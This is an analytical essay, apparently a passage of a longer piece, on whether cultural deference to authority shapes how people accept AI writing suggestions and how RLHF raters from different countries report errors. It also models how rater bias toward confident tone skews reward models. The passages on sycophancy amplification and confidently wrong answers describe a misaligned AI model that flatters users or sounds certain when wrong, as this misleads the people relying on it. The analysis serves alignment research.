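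In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) adapted the experiment for 73 Indians and 76 Americans and found a larger gap. The AI supplied 44% of the Indians' text and 18% of the Americans', and the Indians accepted about 10% of suggestions, compared with 4.8% for the Americans. The reported editing rates were similar (7.9% for Indians and 6.0% for Americans), but the American figure can't be right. The paper defines the editing rate as the share of all suggestions that people accepted and then modified, so it should be no higher than the share they accepted.

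Neither study measured power distance. Agarwal's team gave participants a questionnaire on ten personal values, and participants from the two countries differed on eight of them, including power, tradition and conformity. But the team used the results only to confirm that the groups differed culturally, not to test whether people with particular values accepted more suggestions. The researchers explain the Indians' higher acceptance by greater trust in AI outside the West and by the help that suggestions give people writing in a second language.

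The Indian writers also often overruled the AI. When they wrote about a public figure, the first name the AI suggested was almost always Western and never matched the person they chose. They ignored it and kept typing. Across both countries, writers pressed Escape for only 0.6% of the suggestions they rejected, so rejecting one rarely took a deliberate act. Some suggestions may have changed people's choices. Sushi, which the AI often suggested first, was the favourite food in three texts by Indians with AI and in none by Indians without it, but numbers this small could easily be due to chance.

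### English, pay and experience with AI

Second-language use could explain much of the gap between Indians and Americans. Nearly all the Indians reported speaking English, but someone who speaks it well may still welcome a ready-made phrase. A writer unsure whether a sentence sounds natural may also trust the AI's version more than their own.

Accepting suggestions also saved time. Agarwal's team paid a fixed 2 dollars for all four texts and a survey. Indians with AI took about 99 seconds less per text than Indians without, and Americans with AI took about 71 seconds less than Americans without. A writer who wants to finish a short paid task has a reason to accept suggestions whatever they think of the AI, especially where 2 dollars buys more.

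The team's survey covered education, occupation and languages but not experience with AI. Gao's team asked about this and found that people who knew more about AI's limitations used less of its text, while how often they used AI made no significant difference. That analysis didn't adjust for country, so the link between knowing AI's limitations and using less of its text may partly reflect a difference between Americans and other participants.

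Some of Gao's participants saw a bar chart at the start showing the AI's supposed values, such as how it ranked family, work and religion. Among Indians in this group, the AI's share of the text was 36%, compared with 51% among Indians who never saw the chart. Among Americans, the shares were 11% and 22%. These figures are rough, since each group had only about 20 people per country. But such a large drop after seeing a bar chart is a little surprising if Indians had been accepting suggestions out of respect for the AI's authority.

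### Writing to a boss in one's own language

*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second-language problem by having Japanese and American employees write in their native languages. Participants wrote three emails to an imagined boss, to ask a favour, disagree or refuse a task. They wrote one without AI. For each of the other two, they could click a button to get a complete AI draft, direct for one email and deferential for the other. In the direct draft of a request for leave, the employee tells the boss that missing a friend's wedding is "truly not an option". In the deferential draft, the employee apologises for a "selfish request".

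| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for both drafts | 96.6% | 64.0% |
| Share of the final email taken from the direct draft | 87% | 95% |
| Share taken from the deferential draft | 90% | 94% |

The Japanese participants were much keener than the Americans to see a draft but kept slightly less of it. The last two rows include only people who asked for both drafts, which leaves out over a third of the Americans. Some people who never asked for a draft said they wanted to express themselves or didn't trust AI with delicate matters. If people who didn't ask for a draft were counted as using none of the AI's text, the Japanese participants would have used more of it overall.

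In this experiment, respect for hierarchy could make people correct the AI more. An employee who worries about offending a superior has good reason to soften a direct draft. Sakai and colleagues suggest this is why Japanese participants kept less of the direct draft, but they didn't measure attitudes to hierarchy. Their measure also drops when someone adds a sentence without changing the AI's text, so a lower score doesn't always mean more corrections.

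Even so, the Japanese participants left most of the blunt wording in place. Their emails based on the direct draft had 3.7 fewer polite or indirect expressions per 100 words than the emails they wrote alone. The researchers can't tell whether people failed to notice the change in tone or noticed it and left it in. Nobody received these emails, so a rude one had no consequences for the writer.

### Connection with AI instead of respect for its rank

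People might also accept an AI's influence without regarding it as a superior. Cultural psychologists distinguish between an independent view of the self, in which people see themselves as separate individuals who act on their surroundings, and an interdependent view, in which they see themselves as connected to others and adjust to their surroundings. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) predict that people with an independent view will want to control AI, while those with an interdependent view will want to connect with it and be more willing to let it influence them.

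The survey included 116 Chinese, 127 European American and 105 African American participants. Earlier research had found that African Americans combine both views of the self. Each participant read about one imagined use of AI, such as managing a home or helping a team, and described the ideal system.

| | Chinese | African American | European American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of controlling the AI (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.08 | 4.21 |
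| Importance of feeling connected to it (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 3.13 | 2.61 |
| Prefer an AI that has autonomy | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Prefer an AI that interacts on its own terms, not people's | 52% | 20% | 20% |

The main differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, income and familiarity with AI. Chinese respondents wanted a connection with AI but still considered control fairly important. The survey measured ideals, and someone who wants an AI to have autonomy may still correct it when it gets a fact wrong.

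Hofstede's index can't explain the differences between the two American groups, since it gives both the same national score. The groups could still differ in how much they accept hierarchy, which Ge and colleagues didn't measure. Comparing China with the United States also can't separate the effect of accepting hierarchy from that of interdependence, because Chinese people may be higher in both.

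The explanations predict different behaviour when the AI's apparent rank changes. Suppose a company introduces the same model to some staff as a senior economist and to others as a trainee. In both roles, the model writes that higher interest rates raised inflation.

| The AI's role | If power distance matters | If interdependence matters |
|---|---|---|
| Senior economist | People who accept hierarchy correct it less than others do | Interdependent people accept more of its influence than others do |
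| Trainee | People who accept hierarchy correct it freely, perhaps more bluntly than others do | Interdependent people still accept more of its influence |
| Long-standing partner of equal rank | Acceptance of hierarchy makes little difference | Interdependent people accept the most influence, or correct it in order to help |

The trainee role is the most useful case, because a manager who believes that juniors should obey seniors has no reason to defer to a trainee and may feel a duty to correct one. If that manager doesn't correct the trainee's mistake, power distance is a poor explanation. The predictions for interdependence are less definite, because a wish for connection can make people avoid a quarrel but can also make them help a partner improve. The test would work only if people took the AI's role seriously, and most participants in the earlier experiment with stars on uniforms apparently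 didn't.

Most chatbots present themselves as assistants, so people high in power distance may see themselves as the chatbot's superior and object when it oversteps. *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans* (2025) reports a result that would fit this. Participants could tag a chatbot's messages during a conversation, and Latin Americans tagged them as "disrespectful" more often than Americans did (p = .043). The researchers attribute this to a mismatch with Latin American norms of communication, which is at least as plausible. The evidence is weak, the tag concerns manners rather than facts, and power distance varies widely within Latin America. Still, the result counts against assuming that people from more hierarchical places won't criticise an AI directly.

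### Trust in AI compared with trust in people

If people saw AI as an authority, they might trust it more than they trust most humans. Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, asked 289 Chinese and 288 American adults how much they trusted various people, AI with a physical body (such as a robot vacuum cleaner) and AI without one (such as a chatbot). In both countries, people trusted AI less than they trusted their families and close friends but more than they trusted strangers.

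Chinese respondents trusted chatbots and similar software considerably more than ordinary friends and relatives they didn't know well (by .77 standard deviations), while Americans trusted the two about equally. A general habit of giving high ratings is unlikely to explain this, because it would raise the scores for friends as well as for AI. However, the comparison is less precise for Americans, because their answers about these friends and relatives were not very consistent with each other (a reliability of .38, where researchers usually want at least .7).

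Zhang and colleagues didn't ask about bosses, teachers or doctors, so we can't tell whether people ranked AI alongside authority figures. People who trust a chatbot more than a distant cousin don't necessarily obey it. People who trust a friend may even find it easier to tell that friend about a mistake.

### Confident answers in four languages

An AI that sounds certain may discourage people from checking its answers, and the effect could vary by language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 English-French, 45 English-German and 45 English-Japanese bilinguals. Participants saw 30 hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, in each of their two languages. For each question, they saw only the start of the AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the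 answer themselves.

The researchers separately measured how often models were wrong when they used strong expressions of certainty. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of how often people would rely on a confidently worded mistake. The figures below are for GPT-4o, now an old model.

| Language | People relied on confident replies | Confident replies that were wrong | Estimated reliance on confident mistakes |
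|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The estimated risk was about 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English, and more of the difference came from the model than from people. Confident replies were wrong 1.3 times as often in Japanese, and people relied on them 1.2 times as often. For a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated risk was 55% in Japanese and 25% in English, again mainly because the model made more confident mistakes in Japanese.

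These are calculations, not observations of people accepting wrong answers. The error rates come from a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the reliance rates come from geography questions. The calculations also assume people would rely on wrong answers as often as right ones, although someone who saw the whole answer might recognise a mistake.

Power distance doesn't explain the ranking of the languages. Hofstede's index puts France well above Japan, yet people relied on confident replies least in French. The bilinguals may not have come from those countries, but the same Japanese speakers relied more on the AI in Japanese than in English, whether it sounded confident or doubtful. A fixed personal attitude to authority can't explain that difference, although switching languages might bring different social norms to mind.

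Rathi and colleagues favour a linguistic explanation. Japanese speakers often use phrases like "I think" even when they are fairly sure, so a reader may take such a phrase as politeness rather than a warning. This would explain the greater reliance on replies that express doubt, but not on confident ones.

### Three reasons to leave a mistake in place

Someone who leaves the sentence about interest rates uncorrected may not have noticed the mistake, may not care, or may not want to contradict the AI.

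| Reason | What the person might think | What could lead to more corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | "That sounds right." | More knowledge, more time or a more familiar language |
| Not caring | "It's good enough." | Higher stakes, or pay that rewards accuracy |
| Not wishing to contradict | "It's wrong, but I shouldn't be the one to say so." | Privacy, or an AI with less apparent authority |

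Failing to notice an error lowers the noticing rate. The other two reasons both lower the reporting rate, so a low reporting rate alone isn't evidence of deference.

Interviews and written explanations offer some evidence about the first two reasons. Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) readily accepted suggestions they only loosely agreed with. One called the suggestions "more like a default", and some didn't feel they were making a choice. Their acceptance looks more like indifference than respect for the AI.

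*Think Before You Accept* (2026) sorts the reasons that writers gave for accepting or rejecting an AI's suggestions for a research proposal. When the AI suggested an interpretation of the results, writers who rejected it mostly pointed to flaws in its logic (22 cases). Most often, those who accepted it gave only vague approval (15 cases), which suggests that many hadn't noticed a problem. Reluctance to contradict the AI isn't among the listed reasons for accepting, but people may not admit to it or may hide it behind vague approval.

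Comparing silent edits with chat replies could help isolate the third reason. In a document, a writer can delete the claim about interest rates without addressing the AI, while in a chat the same person has to tell the AI it is wrong. People who are reluctant to contradict should fix the mistake in the document but not in the chat, while people who don't care should leave it in both.

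## What raters from different countries do when they judge AI answers

Studies of AI-assisted writing are a weak test of whether people hold back criticism, because nobody asks the writers to criticise the AI. Developers do ask raters to criticise it, so if people from more hierarchical countries report fewer of the errors they notice, their ratings should show this. Researchers now have ratings from dozens of countries, but most of these ratings record which answer people preferred rather than which mistakes they noticed.

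### Where the raters live

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model from 2022 that preceded ChatGPT, learned from the judgments of about 40 contractors. Among the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. Hofstede's power distance index is 94 for the Philippines and 80 for Bangladesh, compared with 40 for the United States, so people from hierarchical countries had a large influence on what the model learned. But OpenAI had selected the contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers, so they may not have been typical of people in their countries.

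Some recent rater pools are far larger. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a preference dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, for which more than 6,400 raters compared pairs of AI answers. The raters came from 77 countries and regions according to the paper, or more than 80 according to the slides by Wang and colleagues. For most tasks, the pool was less mixed than either number suggests.

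| Type of task | Largest groups of raters | Share in the US, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | US 57%, Britain 17%, Canada 11% | 89% |
| Science and mathematics | US 59%, Britain 17%, Canada 10% | 90% |
| Coding | US 25%, India 20%, Egypt 15% | 36% |
| Languages other than English | China 13%, South Korea 7%, Taiwan 6% | 14% |

All five countries in the last column score 40 or lower on Hofstede's index. Any effect of deference on ratings should therefore be small for the general questions in this dataset and larger for coding and other languages. But a rater's location is only a rough guide to culture.

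The raters who worked in other languages were more cautious. They often called one answer only slightly better than the other, while the other groups more often called it clearly better. This looks like the reluctance that the hypothesis predicts, but Wang and colleagues suggest two simpler explanations. A different company managed these raters and may have trained them differently, and their prompts may have been easier, which would make the answers closer in quality. The raters for NVIDIA's previous dataset, which was entirely in English, showed the same caution, so culture isn't needed to explain it.

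The published dataset is also poorly suited to measuring how lenient individual raters were. Three to five people judged each pair, and NVIDIA kept only the three verdicts that agreed most. If one rater out of five spotted a mistake that the others missed, NVIDIA probably dropped that rater's verdict.

### Separating the country from the person and the answer

A rating depends on the answer, the rater's country, the rater's own habits and chance. To isolate the effect of country, researchers need many people from each country to judge the same answers. Otherwise, a low rating from Kenya and a high one from Britain may mean only that the Kenyan rater saw a worse answer.

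PRISM, a preference dataset from 2024, covers 1,500 people in 75 countries, but each prompt has only one rater, according to a comparison of datasets in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Differences between countries are therefore mixed up with differences between conversations. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) also point out in *PLURAL* that the United States and Britain supplied more than 40% of the participants. That leaves an average of about twelve people for each of the other countries.

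Two earlier datasets, from projects led by Google researchers, are better designed for this purpose. In the larger part of DICES (2023), 173 people in the United States and India judged the safety of 990 chatbot conversations. Each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings, so researchers can estimate how much of the variation comes from the conversation and how much from the rater. But the raters came from only two countries, which differ in income, religion and much else besides power distance.

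In D3CODE (2024), more than 4,000 people in 21 countries rated about 4,500 sentences for offensiveness. Ratings differed substantially between regions, and the study linked these differences partly to raters' moral values. It also measured how much weight each rater gave to authority, which is fairly close to power distance orientation. However, the sentences were online comments, not AI answers. Also, someone who respects authority may find an insult to a religious leader more offensive, which would reflect a different moral standard rather than a reluctance to object.

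*Cultivating Pluralism* describes the Community Alignment project, the largest of these comparisons. Meta's researchers first surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast, and chose the best of four answers to each. For most prompts, the answers varied along one of two dimensions that explain much of the difference between countries in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first dimension runs from traditional values, which include deference to authority, to secular and rational ones, and the second from a concern with security to a concern with self-expression.

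People's preferences among answers varied widely within each country but were similar across the five countries. The researchers concluded that neither dimension explained differences between countries for these prompts. India ranks far above the United States on Hofstede's power distance index, so a strong national preference for deferential answers would probably have shown up.

General surveys of values suggest much larger differences between countries. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on survey answers from 500 people in India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, it identified a person's country 89% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the statistical model used all of a person's answers at once, while Meta looked at two averages. Even so, people from different countries may differ widely in what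 they think about religion or obedience, but hardly at all when they choose between two wedding toasts.

Meta then collected the preference dataset of 233,319 comparisons by about 3,600 raters in the same countries. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, and raters explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. Researchers could search these explanations for people who noticed a mistake in an answer and chose it anyway. They can't detect withheld objections from the choices alone, because a rater who thinks all the answers are wrong still has to pick one.

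### Opinions, standards and withheld objections

*JuICE* (2026), a study of cultural errors in AI answers, gives the example of an AI-written story set in Bangladesh. The story puts a character in a coffee shop, where a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. A Bangladeshi rater could have several reasons for not marking the coffee shop as an error.

| Reason | What the rater might think | What the rater does if someone else marks it |
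|---|---|---|
| Different opinion | "Plenty of people here go to coffee shops." | Rejects the error |
| Different standard | "A tea stall is more typical, but this isn't a mistake." | Rejects the error |
| Oversight | Nothing, having read past it | Confirms the error |
| Withheld objection | "It's wrong, but it isn't my place to say so." | Probably confirms the error |

The hypothesis predicts a distortion only where raters withhold objections. A developer that also treats different opinions and standards as errors in the data would discard what people really think.

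Raters' standards can differ widely even within one part of the world. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) collected 29,214 ratings of Arabic answers from native speakers in Egypt, Sudan, Syria, Qatar and Algeria. Three people rated each answer's cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5 and explained every rating. Each of the 50 most disputed answers received both a 1 and a 5, and in almost every case both raters gave coherent reasons. They disagreed mainly about whether a good answer should take an openly Arab and Islamic position or present several views fairly. A high rating can therefore reflect what the rater values in an answer rather than reluctance to criticize it.

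These raters were also willing to criticise, although the Arab countries rank high on Hofstede's index. On questions about vice and prohibited conduct, GPT-5 averaged 2.5 out of 5 and the Chinese model Qwen3-30B averaged 2.0. No group from a less hierarchical region rated the same answers, so Americans or Danes with the same standards might have been harsher. Raters also saw six answers side by side, which probably makes it easier to give some low marks.

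### How far people in one country agree

A country's average is a poor guide to individual people's judgements if they apply very different standards. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) measured how much raters from the same country agreed, with five raters in each of twelve countries. Each rater read 31 short texts about an AI's behaviour and decided whether the AI had done something wrong, partly done something wrong or done nothing wrong.

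One text concerns *usog*, a Filipino folk belief that a stranger's attention can make a child ill. The AI rejects this explanation and lists medical causes, but helps the user keep a log of visits and symptoms for the doctor. Raters had to decide whether the AI had encouraged a delusion. Raters who agreed on what the AI did could still disagree about whether it was wrong to help with the log.

Ayad and colleagues report agreement as a weighted kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was .28 overall, .54 in Nigeria, .52 in Egypt, .36 in the United States, .13 in India and .10 in France. Agreement in India and France was so low that replacing one or two of the five raters could easily change the country's majority verdict.

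Agreement among raters was only weakly related to power distance. The correlation is about .3 using Hofstede's regional scores for Egypt, Nigeria and Uganda, and with twelve countries it would have to be at least .58 to be statistically significant. High agreement also doesn't rule out that all five raters were reluctant to correct the AI.

Raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter than the others about AI answers that relied on stereotypes. The hypothesis would not predict this, because all three countries rank above the United States on power distance. But a language model had written a separate version of each text for each country, so the Nigerian raters may have been stricter because the stereotypes in their version were worse. Pay also varied by country, from 5 dollars an hour in India to 15 in Germany and Canada.

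### Marking errors in four countries

*JuICE* comes closer to testing the hypothesis because its raters had to find errors themselves and then judge errors that others had found. The 44 raters were native speakers, ten each in the United States, South Korea and Indonesia and fourteen in Bangladesh. The AI answers, limited to 400 words each, were stories, creative ideas and practical advice set in the rater's country. American raters read them in English, and the others read some in English and some in their national language. Each combination of country and language had 150 answers.

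In the first stage, two raters independently highlighted anything in an answer that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong. For each error, they gave its type, explained what was wrong and rated how serious it was. Two AI models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, did the same. In the second stage, each rater judged the errors that the models and the other rater marked. The final dataset contains 7,470 errors that every rater who checked them accepted.

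| Country and language | Hofstede's index | Errors raters marked per answer | Errors Gemini marked per answer | Share of Gemini's errors that raters confirmed | Share of the other rater's errors that they confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 40 | 2.44 | 1.55 | 84% | 64% |
| South Korea, Korean | 60 | 1.93 | 4.90 | 91% | 79% |
| South Korea, English | 60 | 2.02 | 4.80 | 91% | 82% |
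| Indonesia, Indonesian | 78 | 3.46 | 3.88 | 88% | 72% |
| Indonesia, English | 78 | 2.02 | 4.38 | 89% | 76% |
| Bangladesh, Bengali | 80 | 2.92 | 9.47 | 91% | 87% |
| Bangladesh, English | 80 | 1.00 | 4.99 | 88% | 73% |

On English answers, raters from countries with higher power distance tended to mark fewer errors. The correlation across the four countries was −.76, which appears to support the hypothesis. But when raters worked in their national languages, those from more hierarchical countries tended to mark more errors, with a correlation of +.64. With four countries, neither correlation is close to statistical significance. Still, a general reluctance to criticise AI should not reverse when the same group of people switches languages.

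The language of the answers explains more. Indonesian raters marked 3.46 errors per answer in Indonesian and 2.02 in English, although Gemini found slightly more errors in the English answers. Someone reading in a second language may miss an awkward phrase, or notice it but not feel sure enough to object. But the Korean raters marked about as many errors in English as in Korean.

The number of errors in the answers also differed. Gemini marked six times as many in the Bengali answers as in the American ones. AI models tend to miss subtle cultural errors, so Gemini's counts aren't a neutral measure, but they show why the raters' totals alone are misleading. Bangladeshis working in Bengali marked more errors than Americans did, yet they probably also left far more unmarked.

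The kinds of errors raters marked also differed. About 70% of the errors that American raters marked were subtle, such as the wrong connotation or missing cultural context, compared with 36% for Bangladeshis reading Bengali. *JuICE* suggests that obvious language mistakes may have distracted the Bangladeshi raters from subtler problems. If so, they left some errors unmarked because they didn't notice them, rather than out of reluctance to report them.

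People who hold back criticism would presumably hold back minor complaints first, so the number of minor errors raters marked may be a further clue. The Americans marked 1.20 minor errors per answer, while the Bangladeshis marked 0.50 in Bengali and 0.20 in English, and the Koreans marked fewer than 0.50 in either language. These differences fit the hypothesis, but the Indonesians marked 1.16 minor errors per answer in their own language, almost as many as the Americans.

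### Confirming errors they had not marked

The second stage helps explain why raters had left errors unmarked. A rater who confirms an error after someone else has marked it evidently agrees that it is an error, so the rater either overlooked it earlier or saw it and didn't report it. The test comes close to separating how often raters notice errors from how often they report them, because it removes raters who disagree that there is an error.

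In *JuICE*'s English answers about Bangladesh, a typical rater confirmed at least about 3.4 errors per answer that they hadn't marked earlier. This minimum has to be estimated from the table, because the paper's confirmation rates also include errors the raters had already found. Gemini marked 4.99 errors per answer, and raters confirmed 88% of them, or about 4.4. The raters had marked only 1.00 per answer, so even if Gemini also marked all of those, about 3.4 of the confirmed errors remain.

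The same calculation gives a minimum of 5.7 for Bengali, about 2.5 for Korean, 2.4 for English in South Korea and 1.9 for English in Indonesia. The minimum is zero for the Americans and for Indonesians working in Indonesian, because they marked more errors than they later confirmed from Gemini's list. The true numbers may be higher for every group, because raters and Gemini often marked different errors.

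Bangladesh has the highest power distance of the four countries and the most errors that raters confirmed but hadn't marked. Raters may have withheld objections, but the work of marking errors could also explain this. They had to highlight, classify and explain each error they marked and rate its severity, whereas to confirm an error they mainly had to agree that it was one. A rater who finds many mistakes in a short Bengali text may mark only the worst.

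Acquiescence may also have led raters to confirm errors they didn't believe in. A rater who agreed with everything would confirm every error and so appear to have missed many. To detect this, the researchers could have included false errors, such as an ordinary sentence marked as wrong.

In every country and language, raters confirmed errors marked by the AI models more often than errors marked by other raters. Deference to AI could produce this result if raters knew or guessed who had marked an error. But the gap between Gemini and the other rater was widest in the United States, at 20 percentage points, and narrowest for Bengali, at 4. The models also marked a larger share of plain mistakes, which are easier to agree on than questions of connotation.

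To distinguish a missed error from a withheld objection, the researchers would need to know whether the rater noticed the error when first reading the answer. They could ask, but a rater who kept quiet out of deference might not admit it. *JuICE* was designed to test AI models as judges, so the researchers had no reason to ask this or to measure raters' power distance.

### Why ten raters can't represent a country

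Only ten people judged the 300 answers behind the figures for South Korea. Having them judge more answers would show more precisely how they behave, but it would not make them any more typical of South Korea.

As a rough guide, if the number of errors marked per answer has a standard deviation of 1.5 among raters within a country, two countries with ten raters each would have to differ by about 1.4 errors per answer for the gap to be statistically significant. On English answers, only the gap between the United States and Bangladesh is that large, and two unusually thorough Americans could account for much of it.

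The groups were also skewed in ways that adding more raters of the same kind wouldn't fix. *JuICE* recruited mainly through universities and an online research platform. Three of the ten Americans were 45 or older, but nobody in the other countries was. Thirteen of the fourteen Bangladeshis were men and nine of the ten Koreans were women, so any difference between those two groups could just as well be due to gender.

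## How reluctance to object changes preference data and the trained model

Reluctance to object does no harm in training when it makes raters equally generous to every answer, because they can still choose the better of two. Some other kinds of reluctance make the model write worse answers.

### From choices to rewards

A reward model gives each answer a number, called its reward. Developers usually connect rewards to choices with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

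chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

The probability that the rater chooses answer A is the logistic function of A's reward minus B's. If the two rewards are equal, the rater is equally likely to choose either answer. If A's reward is higher by 1, the rater chooses A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

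Training applies the formula in reverse to find rewards that would make the recorded choices likely. If raters chose A 73% of the time, the best-fitting reward gap is 1. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that in practice most pairs of answers get only one label. The reward model therefore has to learn from patterns across many pairs, such as how often raters choose the more confident answer.

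### Leniency, quality and tone

A simple model helps to show which kinds of reluctance get into the rewards. Suppose that a rater scores each answer like this:

score = leniency + b × quality + c × authoritative tone

Leniency is the amount a rater adds to every answer's score, whether the answer is good or bad. The number b is how much quality affects the score, and c is how much the rater adds when an answer sounds confident. A rater who misses errors has a low b, and so does one who notices them but won't lower the score. A rater who treats the AI as an authority probably has a high c, but so does one who just likes confident prose.

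When a rater compares two answers, the gap between their scores is b times the difference in quality plus c times the difference in tone. Leniency adds the same amount to both scores, so it cancels out. A generous rater and a strict one therefore make the same choices if they have the same b and c.

Leniency doesn't cancel when developers pool ratings from different people. A strict rater might have a leniency of 2 and a generous one 3.5. Both have a b of 1, and tone doesn't affect their ratings. The strict rater sees only a correct answer (quality 1) and gives it 3 out of 5. The generous rater sees only a wrong answer (quality 0) and gives it 3.5. The pooled ratings make the wrong answer look better, although both raters would have chosen the correct one if they had seen both.

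Scores can vary much more with the rater than with what is being rated. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) analysed reviewers' scores for recordings of an AI agent. Changes in the agent from one fortnight to the next explained 1.4% of the variation in scores. Adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the many-facet Rasch model to ratings of hate speech. The model accounts for differences between raters by estimating each rater's severity.

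In the study of the AI agent, reviewers differed in severity when they judged a matter of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly at all when they recorded an event, such as whether the video froze. A single adjustment for each reviewer would therefore not have been enough. If the same is true of chatbot ratings, leniency will distort scores for helpfulness more than counts of plain factual errors.

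A low b weakens the signal in comparisons too. A rater with a b of 1 who compares a correct answer with an equally confident wrong one chooses the correct one 73% of the time. With a b of 0.25, this falls to 56%, and a developer needs about 14 times as many labels to tell which answer is better. Buying many labels for each pair soon becomes expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that it takes 35 labels to estimate how raters split on a single pair, to within ten percentage points and with 95% confidence, if nine in ten prefer the same answer, and 97 if they are evenly divided.

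Raters with a low b still choose the correct answer more than half the time, so the reward model can learn the right ranking from enough data. A high c is more dangerous because extra data only give the reward model stronger evidence that raters like an authoritative tone.

### A correct answer that hedges against a wrong one that doesn't

In an invented example, a user asks why a central bank raised interest rates. Answer A is correct and hedged, saying that high inflation was probably the reason (quality 1, tone 0). Answer B is wrong and confident, saying that the rise in rates forced inflation up (quality 0, tone 1). All the raters have a b of 1, but half care little about tone and half care a lot.

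| | Raters with c = 0.2 | Raters with c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for A, leaving out leniency | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Score for B, leaving out leniency | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Gap in favour of A | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Chance of choosing A | 69% | 38% |

If the developer pools the two groups equally, the correct answer, A, wins only about 53% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of about 0.14, compared with 0.8 if only the first group had judged. If more than about 61% of the raters belonged to the second group, the wrong answer would get the higher reward.

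Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the same step in their argument about raters under stress, averaging the choices of raters in different states and fitting one reward to the result. The shared bias they warn of can survive this step even when raters' states are independent of one another.

The developer can't tell from the choices between A and B why the second group prefers B. Raters with a b of 0.2 and a c of 0.7 would also choose A 38% of the time. They care much less about tone but barely respond to the error, perhaps because they are reading in a second language. To separate the two explanations, the developer would also need pairs that differ only in quality and pairs that differ only in tone.

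The damage also depends on what other answers the model can write. Every rater in the example would prefer an answer that is both correct and confident to either A or B, so a model that can correctly explain why the bank raised rates can satisfy both groups. The problem arises when the model can't explain it. Given two wrong answers, one hedged and one confident, the pooled raters choose the confident one about 68% of the time, a gap of 0.77. They reward confidence in a wrong answer much more clearly than they reward A for being correct.

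### How training magnifies the gap

The developer next adjusts the language model to earn higher rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of this step:

new chance of an answer ∝ original chance × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β measures how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose the original model wrote A and B equally often.

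| Raters | Learned gap in favour of A | Correct after mild training (β = 1) | Correct after strong training (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with c = 0.2 | 0.8 | 69% | 98% |
| Half and half | 0.14 | 53% | 66% |
| All with c = 1.5 | −0.5 | 38% | 8% |

Strong training pushes the model toward whichever answer the rewards favour, even if that answer is wrong. The model therefore becomes nearly always right if the raters care little about tone, and nearly always wrong if they all care a lot.

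Biased rewards do less damage to a model that already gives the correct answer reliably. If the original model gave answer B only 1% of the time, strong training on the last group's rewards would raise this to about 11%, not 92%. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about sycophancy, in which a model endorses a user's false belief. Bias in the rewards has little effect when the model almost always gives the same answer whatever the user believes. In their computational experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and training moved the models' behaviour accordingly. They studied raters who favour agreement with the user, so their results support the mechanism but don't show who defers to a confident AI.

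Some developers also have the model write several answers and use the one with the highest reward. The direction of the gap then matters more than its size. In the example, a reward model would pick A over B whether the gap was 0.14 or 0.8. But real reward models make errors, and an error of 0.2 would be enough to reverse the smaller gap.

### Ties, flags and rewrites

The basic Bradley-Terry formula doesn't allow ties, so a developer who lets raters call two answers equal has to drop the ties or count each tie as half a win for each answer. Choosing a tie is the easiest way for a rater to avoid rejecting an answer.

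| What the raters do | Choose A | Choose B | Tie | Gap if ties are dropped | Gap if ties count as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say what they think | 60 | 20 | 20 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Half of those with a preference call it a tie | 30 | 10 | 60 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| Only half of those who prefer A call it a tie | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

If raters are equally reluctant to reject either answer, the developer can drop the ties and lose only data. If they are reluctant to reject only the confident answer, both methods make A look worse than the raters think it is.

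Ghafouri and colleagues recommend letting raters answer "unsure" or "cannot judge" without penalty and tracking how often they do. This option alone may reveal little. For the PluriHarms dataset, people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI were on a scale from 0 to 100, or could choose "unsure". According to *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), 14,725 of the 15,000 possible ratings are valid numbers, so raters chose "unsure" less than 2% of the time.

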